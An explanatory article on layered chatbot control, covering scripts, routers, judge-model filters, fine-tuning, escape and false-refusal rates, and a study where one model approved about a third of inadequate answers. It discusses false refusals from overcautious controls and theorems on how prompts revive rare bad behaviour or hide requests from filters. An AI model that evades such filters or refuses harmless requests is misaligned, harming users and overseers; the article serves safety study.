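# Controlling chatbots that combine scripted and generated dialogue

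## How scripts, retrieval and generation work together in one chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in text or speech. In older chatbots, people wrote all the replies in advance and the program chose among them. Newer ones contain a language model, a neural network that composes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many chatbots now use both prewritten replies and replies composed by a language model, and ordinary program code determines which method produces each reply.

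A chatbot that combines scripted and generated dialogue is a *layered system*: rules, routers or filters around the language model control its behavior while it runs. The alternative is *end-to-end fine-tuning*, in which developers train one model further until it behaves as they want, without adding separate controls at run time. The model inside a layered system has usually had some of this training too. The approaches differ in what a developer can promise a business such as a pharmacy or an airline, which wants to know that its chatbot will not tell customers anything dangerous or false. The question is whether layers support that promise better than training alone.

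### Scripted, retrieved and generated replies

A *script* is a set of replies and an order of steps that people wrote before the conversation started. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention*, a 2026 randomized trial, likens scripted chatbots to interactive flowcharts in which developers or subject experts have hard-coded every possible response. A pharmacist could review and approve every sentence such a program can send, but the program cannot answer a question nobody foresaw. It often fails even to work out what the user wants. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a 2025 meta-analysis, notes that these systems struggle with ambiguous or nonstandard messages.

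*Retrieval* means finding stored text that matches the user's message. The program can show that text unchanged, as Roby, a chatbot for people giving up smoking, did. *Chatting your way to quitting* explains that Roby's developers wrote several versions of many utterances and let the program pick the best fit for the topic, the user and the conversation so far. They did this partly to keep out harmful information that an uncontrolled language model might produce. A program can also give the retrieved text to a language model as material for a new reply. The reply can then combine several passages, but the model may misstate them. Either way, the answer depends on what is stored. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes a test in which a model using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly answered 70% of questions about the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those about the leaders of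 2018.

The *generative component* is a language model that writes new text during the conversation. This lets it respond to any message in the user's own terms, but it also means nobody can read through its possible replies beforehand.

### One message through a layered system

Suppose a British online pharmacy runs a chatbot. Although the pharmacy is invented, the medical advice in its files is real. A customer writes that two paracetamol tablets didn't relieve last week's headache, and asks whether a double dose is safe just this once.

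For this customer, a double dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) would be four 500 mg tablets. The pharmacy's document store contains the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, which sets one dose at one or two of these tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. The right answer is therefore no, even though four tablets are only half the daily maximum. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because it had checked only the daily total.

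The message passes through the parts in roughly the order shown in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* for NeMo Guardrails, a software library that puts controls around language models.

| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The customer's message | Pass it on or block it |
| Router | The message, the last few turns, a list of destinations | Pick one destination |
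| Retrieval | The message as a search query, the store of approved leaflets | Return the closest passages |
| Generative component | Standing instructions, the conversation, the passages | Write a draft |
| Output filter | The draft and the passages | Pass the draft or block it |
| Fallback | Only the signal that something failed | Send a fixed text, call a person |

A *filter* checks the user's message or a drafted reply and can block it. The pharmacy's input filter checks the message for abuse and for attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, and finds neither. NVIDIA's companion page, *Guardrail Types*, lists checks on user input and model output as the most common kinds.

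The *router* sends each message to a script, to retrieval, to the generative component or to a person. Here it uses its own language model to distinguish a dose question from an order inquiry or small talk, so the first decision in an otherwise rule-bound system is a statistical guess. Google Cloud acknowledges in the documentation for Dialogflow CX, its tool for building chatbots, that recognizing what the user intends "may not be completely deterministic", although the designer has complete control over the flow and the replies after that. In this case the router classifies the question correctly. If it had chosen small talk, the question would have gone to the generative component with no leaflet attached.

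The *rule layer* now starts the retrieval. This layer is ordinary program code that decides which step comes next, which component replies or which action is allowed. The search returns the passage on 500 mg tablets, but it might as easily have returned the one on 1 g tablets from the same page, because the customer never mentioned the strength. The search also does not account for the customer's weight, though the NHS advises that people under 50 kg may need a lower dose.

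The generative component uses the passage to draft a reply saying that four tablets are fine as a one-off, as long as the customer takes no more than eight in 24 hours. The draft is wrong, even though it is fluent and repeats a true figure from the leaflet. Supplying the facts does not reliably prevent such errors. When Kousar and colleagues gave eight language models a sheet of dosing facts, accuracy rose for all eight. However, the share of prohibited doses they approved barely changed, with a median change of zero, and six of the models became worse at identifying questions that lacked the information needed to answer them.

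A list of forbidden words would not catch this draft. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, sorts the failures of a model's reply into six kinds and identifies "plausible but wrong" as the only one that no check can detect from the reply alone. Detecting it requires a source to compare with, a second reader or a person. The pharmacy's output filter therefore receives the leaflet passage along with the draft. It uses a *judge model*, a language model that decides one question about a message or reply, to check whether the draft permits more than the passage does. The judge model returns "yes", so the rule layer blocks the draft.

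The customer gets the *fallback*, a fixed reply or handover used when a check fails or nothing matches. It tells the customer never to take a double dose of paracetamol, in wording the pharmacy has borrowed from the Irish health service, the HSE. It adds that anyone who has already taken more than the leaflet allows should contact NHS 111, and it brings a pharmacist into the chat. Other triggers call for milder fallbacks. Rasa, a maker of chatbot software, documents one for unclear messages, in which the program asks the user to rephrase, then to confirm what they meant, and only then sends a default reply or hands over to a person.

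This run ended well because the judge model was right. If it had passed the draft, an unsafe reply would have reached the user despite the controls, which is called an *escape*. The judge could also make the opposite mistake and block a correct reply telling a customer that two tablets are fine. When a control blocks a harmless message or reply, it is called a *false refusal*. More caution means fewer escapes but more false refusals, sometimes many more. In one of Kousar and colleagues' conditions, the prompt reminded the models to check strength, timing, earlier doses and missing information. GPT-5.4-mini then approved none of the 114 prohibited doses, down from 22.8%. But it got only about 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer right, and its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, below the 32.2% that a program would have scored by always answering yes.

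### The same message through a fine-tuned model

Without scripts, retrieval or checks, a chatbot sends the customer's question to a single model along with some standing instructions, then displays whatever the model writes. Apart from the question and instructions, the reply depends on the model's weights, the many numbers inside it that training has set.

A model is first trained to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. *From Tokens To Agents (2026)* explains that the resulting base model completes text and does not follow instructions. Given the headache question, it might well continue with a second question in the same style, as a web forum page would.

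*Supervised fine-tuning* turns it into something that answers. People collect requests x together with good answers y, and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

loss = −log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the example answers. The pharmacy would write thousands of questions about doses, with answers that follow the leaflet and refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist.

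Training on preferences comes next. The model produces several answers to one request and people mark which they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b,

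loss = −log σ( β log (π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log (π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) )

where π₀ is the model before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how tightly training ties the new model to the old one. Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer has become since the stage began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, using 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration. Most of the change happened early in supervised fine-tuning. In one Llama model, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training steps. Preference training on a standard dataset then changed the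 stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same side. It changed them more when the pairs were built to disagree. The study measured opinions rather than doses, but the finding probably applies to the pharmacy's chatbot too. If the preferred and rejected answers differ only in politeness, the model will just learn to be polite.

Such training reduces unsupported information but does not eliminate it. Türkoğlu cites figures showing that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human feedback, added information absent from the supplied text in 21% of summary and question-answering cases, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-3. He also cautions that matching people's preferences does not establish truth or safety.

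A model trained well on the pharmacy's examples would most likely tell the customer no, give the limit and suggest asking a pharmacist, in a friendlier tone than the fallback. That would be a better reply than the layered system gave. But training only changes how likely each reply is, so the model could still approve four tablets, and its reply can vary from one run to the next. Kousar and colleagues asked every model each question five times, and a model's answers matched its most common answer between 80.5% and 93.6% of the time.

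### A guarantee by construction and a measured failure rate

When the output filter in the layered pharmacy chatbot blocks a draft, the customer always receives the exact fallback text. This is a *guarantee by construction*, a property that holds for every input because the program has no other possible behavior. An engineer can confirm it by reading the code. The guarantee does not cover whether the filter blocks the drafts that it should.

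The pharmacy has to test the chatbot to learn how often it fails. Suppose staff send 1,000 messages asking about excessive doses, and in 12 cases the chatbot shows a reply that permits too much. The *measured failure rate*, the share of tested cases that went wrong, is 1.2%. The rate for untested cases remains uncertain. If the test messages were a random sample of what customers write, the staff could calculate a margin of error. Even then, zero failures in 1,000 messages would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. The margin means little if customers write in ways the staff never thought of. The models that Kousar and colleagues tested without any controls around them approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of prohibited doses. Several of those models are small and old, and stronger ones may well do better, but testing them would still leave some uncertainty about untested cases.

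Designers can extend a guarantee to more of the conversation. In one pattern from Handschuh and colleagues, the program numbers the passages of an approved text, the language model returns only numbers, and the program prints the corresponding passages word for word. The model cannot invent a dose because it can only select approved passages. Handschuh and colleagues call such a reply "correct by construction rather than by check". They also cite a weaker version from a hackathon, a civil protection alert generator in which the model saw the facts and code checked them afterwards. This version did not guarantee verbatim wording, but the official hazard term and all the facts came through verbatim in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely.

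The chatbot can still choose the wrong numbered passage, as Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge. They treat this as a fault of relevance, not of truth, which is fair for their example of university admission rules but less reassuring in a pharmacy. The NHS allows one or two 500 mg tablets per dose, but only one 1 g tablet. If a customer with 1 g tablets receives the 500 mg passage without its heading, they will read that they can take two tablets, which is double the allowed dose, even though a pharmacist approved every word of the passage.

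### Why designers mix the parts

*Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype pharmacy chatbot, built in Finland, that advises customers on emergency contraceptive pills. The first version followed a fixed graph of conversation states and was too rigid to be of much use. For example, the knowledge base lists "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", while a customer will mention Crohn's or celiac disease. Leaving the matching to a language model alone was unreliable, because when several entries were similar, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model would pick the first one or none. The team ended up using language models that call fixed lookup functions.

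Kousar and colleagues quantified the same dilemma. Their simple rule-based checker could process only 38 of the 230 dosing questions, and got about a third of those right. The program was crude, and mostly had trouble extracting doses and times from everyday prose. The language models answered every question but approved many doses that the rules prohibit. In mental health, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that prewritten content left little room for unpredictable output, whereas designers cannot fully anticipate what a language model will write. The usual compromise is therefore to have a language model interpret the message while written rules control the steps that matter.

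Five kinds of evidence help show whether the compromise works. Theory can establish what a design guarantees if its assumptions hold. Descriptions of published systems show which component decides the final reply, though they come mostly from the builders. Controlled experiments send the same messages to different designs and measure how often each design fails on those messages. Trials involve real users, but usually too few to reveal rare harms. Failure reports prove that a particular failure can happen, but don't show how often it does.

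## What layered control can guarantee in theory

The rule layer can guarantee any property that its code can fully check before a reply goes out or an action takes effect. This covers the wording of replies, the order of steps and the actions the program carries out. A reply can have all of these properties and still be false or wrong for the person who reads it.

### Wording, order and action

The program controls wording by printing only replies from an approved list, as in the numbered-passage pattern from Handschuh and colleagues. If the model returns anything other than a valid entry number, the customer gets the fallback. Developers can therefore clinically validate every response in advance. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), an analysis of patient support chatbots under EU medical device rules, attributes this advantage to rule-based designs.

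The program controls order by holding the sequence of steps and calling the model only inside a step. Suppose a bank's chatbot must confirm a customer's identity before it discusses a balance. The model will usually follow that instruction if it is in the prompt, but if the program runs the balance step only after the identity step has reported success, no message can reverse the two. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching eight web pages and summarizing each one. A model that runs the task itself may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a three-line loop visits all eight. The loop does not make the summaries more accurate, and a fixed order does not ensure that each step was done correctly. If a judge model decides whether the user has answered a question, a mistaken "yes" moves the conversation on without an answer.

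To control actions, the program lets the model request them but carries them out itself. For example, an airline's model can propose a refund, but ordinary code checks the booking against the fare rules before paying it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules this arrangement can enforce, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. Code can enforce a daily transfer limit per recipient, because it can add up the transfers. It can only partly enforce a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, because deciding whether a text contains personal information takes a fallible judge. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take back a completed payment, and blocking the payment beforehand would also stop customers who would have confirmed. In general, code can fully enforce a rule only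 if every violation has a first forbidden step that the code can recognize before it happens.

The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. *Tether* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing formal policies on AI agents, used a test policy with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and warns that policies of this size are easy to get wrong. Its remedy is to have a language model prove that the rules never permit a specified bad state and have the proof checker Lean verify the proof, but someone still has to specify that state. And a rule about refunds doesn't control what the chatbot says, so the code can refuse a refund while the chatbot tells the customer that the money is on its way.

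### Why an approved reply can still be wrong

An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that such a filter exists for a model that can produce any text if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always correctly determines whether an output breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on falsehoods is undecidable if it has to cover every sentence of arithmetic, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

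The theorem still allows accurate filters for chatbots. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible replies, and Amer and colleagues acknowledge that an exact filter then exists, even though no general method constructs it. The theorem also sets no minimum for a filter's average error, so a filter could be wrong about infinitely many texts and still almost never be wrong in use.

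A more common obstacle is missing information. The approved sentence "You can cancel this booking for a full refund" is true of a flexible ticket and false of a basic one, but a check on wording approves it in both cases. If the booking record gives the fare type, the designer can restrict the sentence to customers whose record shows a flexible fare, and the guarantee then covers them. But the record may be wrong, or the customer may be asking about a different booking. If two customers send the same message and have the same record but are in different situations, the program has no basis for treating them differently. When no single answer suits both, any answer it gives will be wrong for at least one of them. The program can avoid this only by asking a question or bringing in a person, and it must first detect that it needs to.

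### Counting the escapes

Outside the guarantees, safety depends on how often each part fails. An example with invented rates shows how the parts combine. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, are risky. The router misses 5% of the risky messages and sends the rest to a safe script. The model answers 10% of the missed messages unsafely, and the filter misses 20% of those unsafe drafts.

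| | Layers with separate weaknesses | Layers with shared blind spots | Fine-tuned model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky messages | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the router | 500 | 500 | no router |
| Answered unsafely | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Missed by the filter | 10 | 40 | no filter |
| Escapes | 10 | 40 | 10 |

In the middle column, the filter misses 80% of the unsafe drafts because it has trouble with the same messages as the router. In the last column, a single fine-tuned model without layers answers 0.1% of the risky messages unsafely. This matches the layered system in the first column and is a quarter of the rate in the middle column. However, the layered system in the first column has only 10 escapes even though it uses a much worse model, which fails on 10% of the risky messages it sees.

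A designer can also put the better model inside the layers. If its 0.1% failure rate also held for the 500 messages that the router misses, one message in ten million would escape. This estimate is optimistic, since messages that are hard for the router may also be hard for the model. In the worst case, all ten of the model's failures are among those 500 messages, and a filter that misses 20% of failures lets two through.

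The calculation for any such system is

escapes = risky messages × P(router misses) × P(unsafe draft, given that the router missed) × P(filter misses, given both)

The multiplication is always valid. The usual mistake is to take the last term from the filter's results on an ordinary test set, even though the filter only receives drafts generated from messages that got past the router.

Safety engineers have long used several protections in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this principle, called defense in depth, to AI. Engineers have also known for decades that redundant parts can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar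 mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect for controls on AI agents, using 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and one judge model missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. On the same assumption, two judge models that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Improving one layer did not always improve the combined result. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had let through.

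These were agent actions rather than chat replies, and no attacker was adapting to the controls. The rule layer also missed more than half of a set of cases from outside the rules' usual domain. Still, the result supports pairing different kinds of control. The pharmacy chatbot's router and output filter were both language models, which is the riskier combination.

The controls also block harmless messages. If they block 1% of the 990,000 harmless ones, they cause 9,900 false refusals. Without controls, the model in the first column would have answered about 1,000 risky messages unsafely, so the layers prevent 990 unsafe replies, or about one for every ten false refusals. Even a 1% error rate causes many false refusals because harmless messages outnumber risky ones 99 to 1. False refusals also add up across layers, since any one layer can cause them. A fine-tuned model also refuses harmless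 requests, so a fair comparison should count unsafe replies and false refusals for both designs.

Adjusting the filter's threshold only trades false blocks for misses, or the reverse. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that, for a given amount of information, each rate of misses has a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of rules can beat. Giving the filter new information can lower that minimum, for example by letting it read the customer's booking as well as the draft.

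### What a clean test proves

Designers don't know these rates and have to estimate them by testing. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

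This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance.

To support a failure rate of 0.1% on risky messages, as in the fine-tuned model's column, testers need about 3,000 risky messages without a failure. Sampling from all messages would take about 300,000, because only one in a hundred is risky. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how little smaller tests reveal about rare failures. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. The same test is useful for failure rates around 1%.

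Layers appear to reduce the number of tests needed to show that escapes are rare. An escape needs three things to go wrong in sequence, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for such sequences, developed for dangerous tasks that an AI agent must complete in stages. Applied to a single message, the formula bounds the combined rate at 0.1% after ten clean tests of each of the three parts, thirty in all. The product of three rates can exceed 1 in 1,000 only if they average around 10% or more, and thirty clean tests would then be unlikely. If this worked in practice, it would be a strong argument for layers, because a single model has no such stages to test separately.

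However, each part has to be tested on the cases that got past the parts before it. The filter's ten tests would need unsafe drafts written in response to messages that the router had missed. In the example, there are only 50 of these per million messages, so collecting ten would take about 200,000 messages. Staff could write test cases instead, but theirs might be easier than the real ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give an extreme case in which one hidden condition, present with probability r, decides the outcome of two stages. The chance of getting through both is then r, whereas multiplying the chances for each stage gives r². If r is 10%, the true chance is ten times the multiplied figure.

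Conversations also break the assumption of independence because each reply depends on what came before. A model that has misunderstood a customer may repeat the error for the next ten turns, and one that has started well may continue well. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) studied turn-by-turn measurements from 202 conversations with language models. If ρ is the correlation between one turn and the next, a cautious estimate of the number of independent observations among n turns is n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Some cumulative measures approached a correlation of 0.94, at which 500 turns count as only about 15 independent observations.

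It is therefore safer to treat each conversation as one test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard correction for questions that come in related groups. The correction ranges from treating every question as separate to treating each group as a single observation. Suppose testers check 3,000 replies from 100 conversations and find no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% if the replies are independent and 3% if all the replies in a conversation pass or fail together.

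Failures also accumulate over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) shows that multiplying the safety guarantees for each turn soon leaves almost no guarantee. A 99% guarantee per turn falls to 82% over 20 turns. Users often rephrase blocked messages, and Ray proves that error rates recorded without the controls may not predict how the system behaves once blocking changes what happens next.

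### Behavior that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if fine-tuning makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. Their proof has four premises.

1. The model's output is a mixture of two sources of text, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The source P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and the weight α of the bad source is small but greater than zero.
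2. The bad source stays bad whatever text precedes it. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average behavior never scores above some negative number γ.
3. The sources remain distinguishable. Each further sentence typical of the bad source favors it over the good one by an average of at least β, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
4. The model's weights are fixed, and the user can write as long a prompt as necessary.

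Each sentence typical of the bad source then multiplies the odds in its favor by roughly e^β. Since the odds grow exponentially, even a tiny starting weight is soon overcome. The theorem states that a prompt of this many sentences is enough to bring the model's average score within ε of γ:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In experiments with Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives five sentences when log 1/α is 18 and seven when it is 30. An attacker would thus need only two more sentences if training made the bad source 160,000 times rarer.

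The first premise is easy to accept, because any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part. The second and third are more doubtful. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained, badly behaved model as a stand-in and tested traits such as disagreeableness. Prompts written by the stand-in changed the behavior of Llama 2 13B chat within a few sentences. But a newer model might become more cautious in response to such text, and then the odds would not keep growing. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable prompt exists, not how often customers would write one.

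Some controls only lengthen the prompt a user needs to make the chatbot misbehave. Standing instructions to behave well lengthen it in proportion to their own length. Generating n replies and sending the best one adds only (log n)/β, which for 100 replies is less than one sentence. This last result assumes the system always sends one of the n replies, so it doesn't cover a filter that can reject them all and use the fallback.

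When a reply comes from a fixed list, the guarantee on its wording holds completely, because text outside the list has no probability of appearing and no prompt can change that. If a language model chooses the entry, though, a prompt may be able to make unsuitable choices common even if they are normally rare. The harm can be no worse than sending that customer the entry most harmful to them.

### Filters weaker than the model they check

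The other limit is that no fast input filter can protect every possible model, which Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under certain assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

1. Nobody has established that the model is safe, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
2. Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
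3. The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect its internal workings.
4. *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are coded messages that are quick to create but take a long series of computing steps to open, even with many computers working in parallel.

Under these assumptions, there are models for which a harmful request can be hidden inside a prompt that looks harmless to any such filter. The model can uncover the request because it can run for longer than the filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for hidden requests and carry them out. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Even so, the proof gives no failure rate for an ordinary chatbot with an ordinary filter.

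A companion theorem describes a model whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem depends on the assumption that harm is hard to recognize, as with a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize.

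This exception covers a fixed list of approved replies. Comparing a reply with the list is easy, however powerful the model that chose it. A short list also leaves little room for a hidden message, since a choice among 64 replies conveys at most six bits of information. The conclusion by Ball and colleagues that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety is too broad when code can recognize a chatbot's forbidden outputs. But a disguised request could pass the input filter and influence which entry the model selects, and it may be hard to check whether that entry suits the customer.

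### Newer theorems

Later work mostly extends these limits rather than overturning them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) combines the limits of training with those of filtering. Training that only adjusts the probabilities of outputs cannot reduce any of them to zero, and filters with limited computing power may not catch the harmful outputs that remain. In the paper's experiments, harmful output fell as the filters did more work, then leveled off above zero for every model. However, the experiments identified harm by keywords, which can flag a harmless reply that mentions a dangerous subject, so false positives may account for part of the harm that remained.

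Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can always predict whether a chatbot that can write and run programs will run one equivalent to a given dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, prediction is possible in principle but impractically hard in general. They also show that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives a similar limit for checkers that must always give the right answer, but the limit does not apply to checkers that may leave some safe programs uncertified.

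Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by controlling actions instead of judging programs in advance. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action and can stop any of them can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, even though no filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will attempt a banned action. An airline chatbot can issue refunds without running programs, by filling in a form with a booking number and an amount. Code can then check both against the fare rules every time.

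## Published designs and which part has the last word

Published chatbots that mix scripted and generated replies differ in what determines the next reply. In some, a script sets the order of steps and calls a language model for narrow tasks. In others, a router picks one of several sources to answer each message. In a third group, the language model interprets every message and proposes what to do, while rules limit which actions it can trigger. Each design leaves at least one decision to a statistical model, and a mistake there can undo much of the control the other parts provide.

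A paper by a system's builders can show that the program has a certain path, such as one that sends generated text to the user unchecked. But the paper describes how the builders intended the system to behave, so it cannot show how often the system behaves that way unless it also reports tests.

### Scripts that call a model for narrow jobs

*Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for a robotics summer camp. The chatbot plays the robot a child is building and asks about the child's goals, plans, progress and feelings, to get the child to reflect on the work. Its script is a *finite state machine*, a fixed set of steps with rules for moving from one to the next. Some steps offer a menu, and the child's choice determines what follows. Others ask for an answer in the child's own words, and only these steps use a language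 model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The model first judges whether the child's answer is relevant and detailed enough. Its prompt contains five to ten sample answers to the question, each with the right verdict and a reason, and a list of details to look for. If the verdict is "yes", the program moves to the next scripted question. If it is "no", the program stays at the same step and has the model write one follow-up question based on the last ten turns. After three follow-ups, the program moves on whatever the child has written.

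One child answered the scripted question "What did you get done today" with just "coding". The judge rejected this answer, and the model wrote a follow-up asking what the child had been coding. The child replied, "I coded my robot to move and say word problems", which is the sort of detail the scripted question was meant to get.

The code fixes the scripted questions, their order and the limit of three follow-ups, but the judge decides whether the child has answered. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts on 88 free-text answers and disagreed with 13. In 12 of those 13, the judge had accepted an answer they considered inadequate, which means it accepted about a third of the 35 inadequate answers. (The shares are approximate because the paper's detailed counts add up to 91 answers.) It accepted one child's "because" as a complete answer to "Why do you feel that way?" Another child gave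 vague and unrelated answers throughout and never got a follow-up.

The follow-up questions went to the child without passing through a separate output filter, although the prompt listed what the model should avoid and researchers watched the conversations as they happened. Only 9 of the 24 follow-ups led to a fuller answer. When one child said they had worked on the robot's hair and lashes that day, the model replied that this didn't seem to be about what the child had worked on, although hair was part of the design task. Another child wrote "leave me alone" and got a further question beginning "I'm still here to help."

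The program was working as designed when it sent that question. The judge checked only whether answers were adequate, the limit on follow-up questions had not been reached, and no rule covered a request to stop. Sharma and colleagues suggest having the model watch for signs of reluctance, but that would add another judge that can make mistakes. A stop button would be more reliable, because code can detect a click with certainty. The study had nine children aged 9 to 13, who chatted for about six minutes each, so it can reveal such problems but can't show how common they would be elsewhere.

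A script can also track something more complex than a list of steps. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a chatbot for training volunteers at the Dutch children's helpline, De Kindertelefoon. The chatbot plays a bullied child and the trainee plays the counselor. Using an approach called belief-desire-intention (BDI), the program stores what the child currently believes, wants and intends to do, and updates this in response to the trainee's messages. If the trainee skips stages of the helpline's five-phase counseling method, the child may leave the chat.

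When the trainee writes, "How does that make you feel?", the program searches more than 2,000 labeled examples for the closest matches. A language model, Llama 3.2, uses these matches to pick the trainee's intent from a fixed list or return "unknown". In this case, it picks asking about feelings. Rules then strengthen the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted and select a reply that exists in four prewritten versions. An older, fully rule-based chatbot sends one of the four at random, such as "It makes me sad... I really don't know what to do." The newer one gives all four to the language model as examples, along with the child's character and current goal, and the model writes a reply in a similar style. Rules still determine what the child feels and wants, but the model writes the final reply.

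The two versions differ most when the trainee's message matches no intent. The older chatbot then sends a fixed line that suits the child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school." The newer one uses a *bypass*, in which the model gets the child's character and goal but no example replies, and the program sends whatever the model writes. The newer chatbot therefore has the least control over its replies to messages the designers did not foresee. In a training exercise for adults, the worst likely result is an unconvincing portrayal of a child. A helpline chatbot with the same bypass would send unchecked text to real children whenever their messages matched no intent.

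Al Owayyed and colleagues had 37 people chat with both versions for 15 minutes each, in random order. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the newer chatbot higher for human-like behavior (0.79 against 0.35) and had a more positive attitude toward it (0.86 against 0.13), and 26 of them preferred it. It also scored slightly higher for engagement (2.01 against 1.84), but that could easily be chance. The participants were graduates recruited online, not helpline volunteers. The study measured how believable and likeable the child was, not whether trainees learned more or how often the generated replies contradicted the scenario. It also tested all three uses of the model together, so it can't show whether the bypass helped or hurt.

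A smaller test looked at the parts separately. The language model identified all 14 intents in 12 sample messages, while the older classifier identified 12 and four human coders identified a median of 13. The coders also rated replies for coherence and fit with the context. The generated replies, including eight from the bypass, scored 6.30 out of 7, against 6.28 for the prewritten ones. So few examples give little evidence about rare bad replies.

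### Routers that choose among sources

Chatbots chose among several sources of replies before today's language models existed. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot launched in China in 2014, collected candidate replies from a retrieval component and a generative one, then chose among them with a trained ranking model. Many university teams in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition took a similar approach. These systems were meant to hold conversations that people would want to continue, so they chose replies largely by how engaging they seemed.

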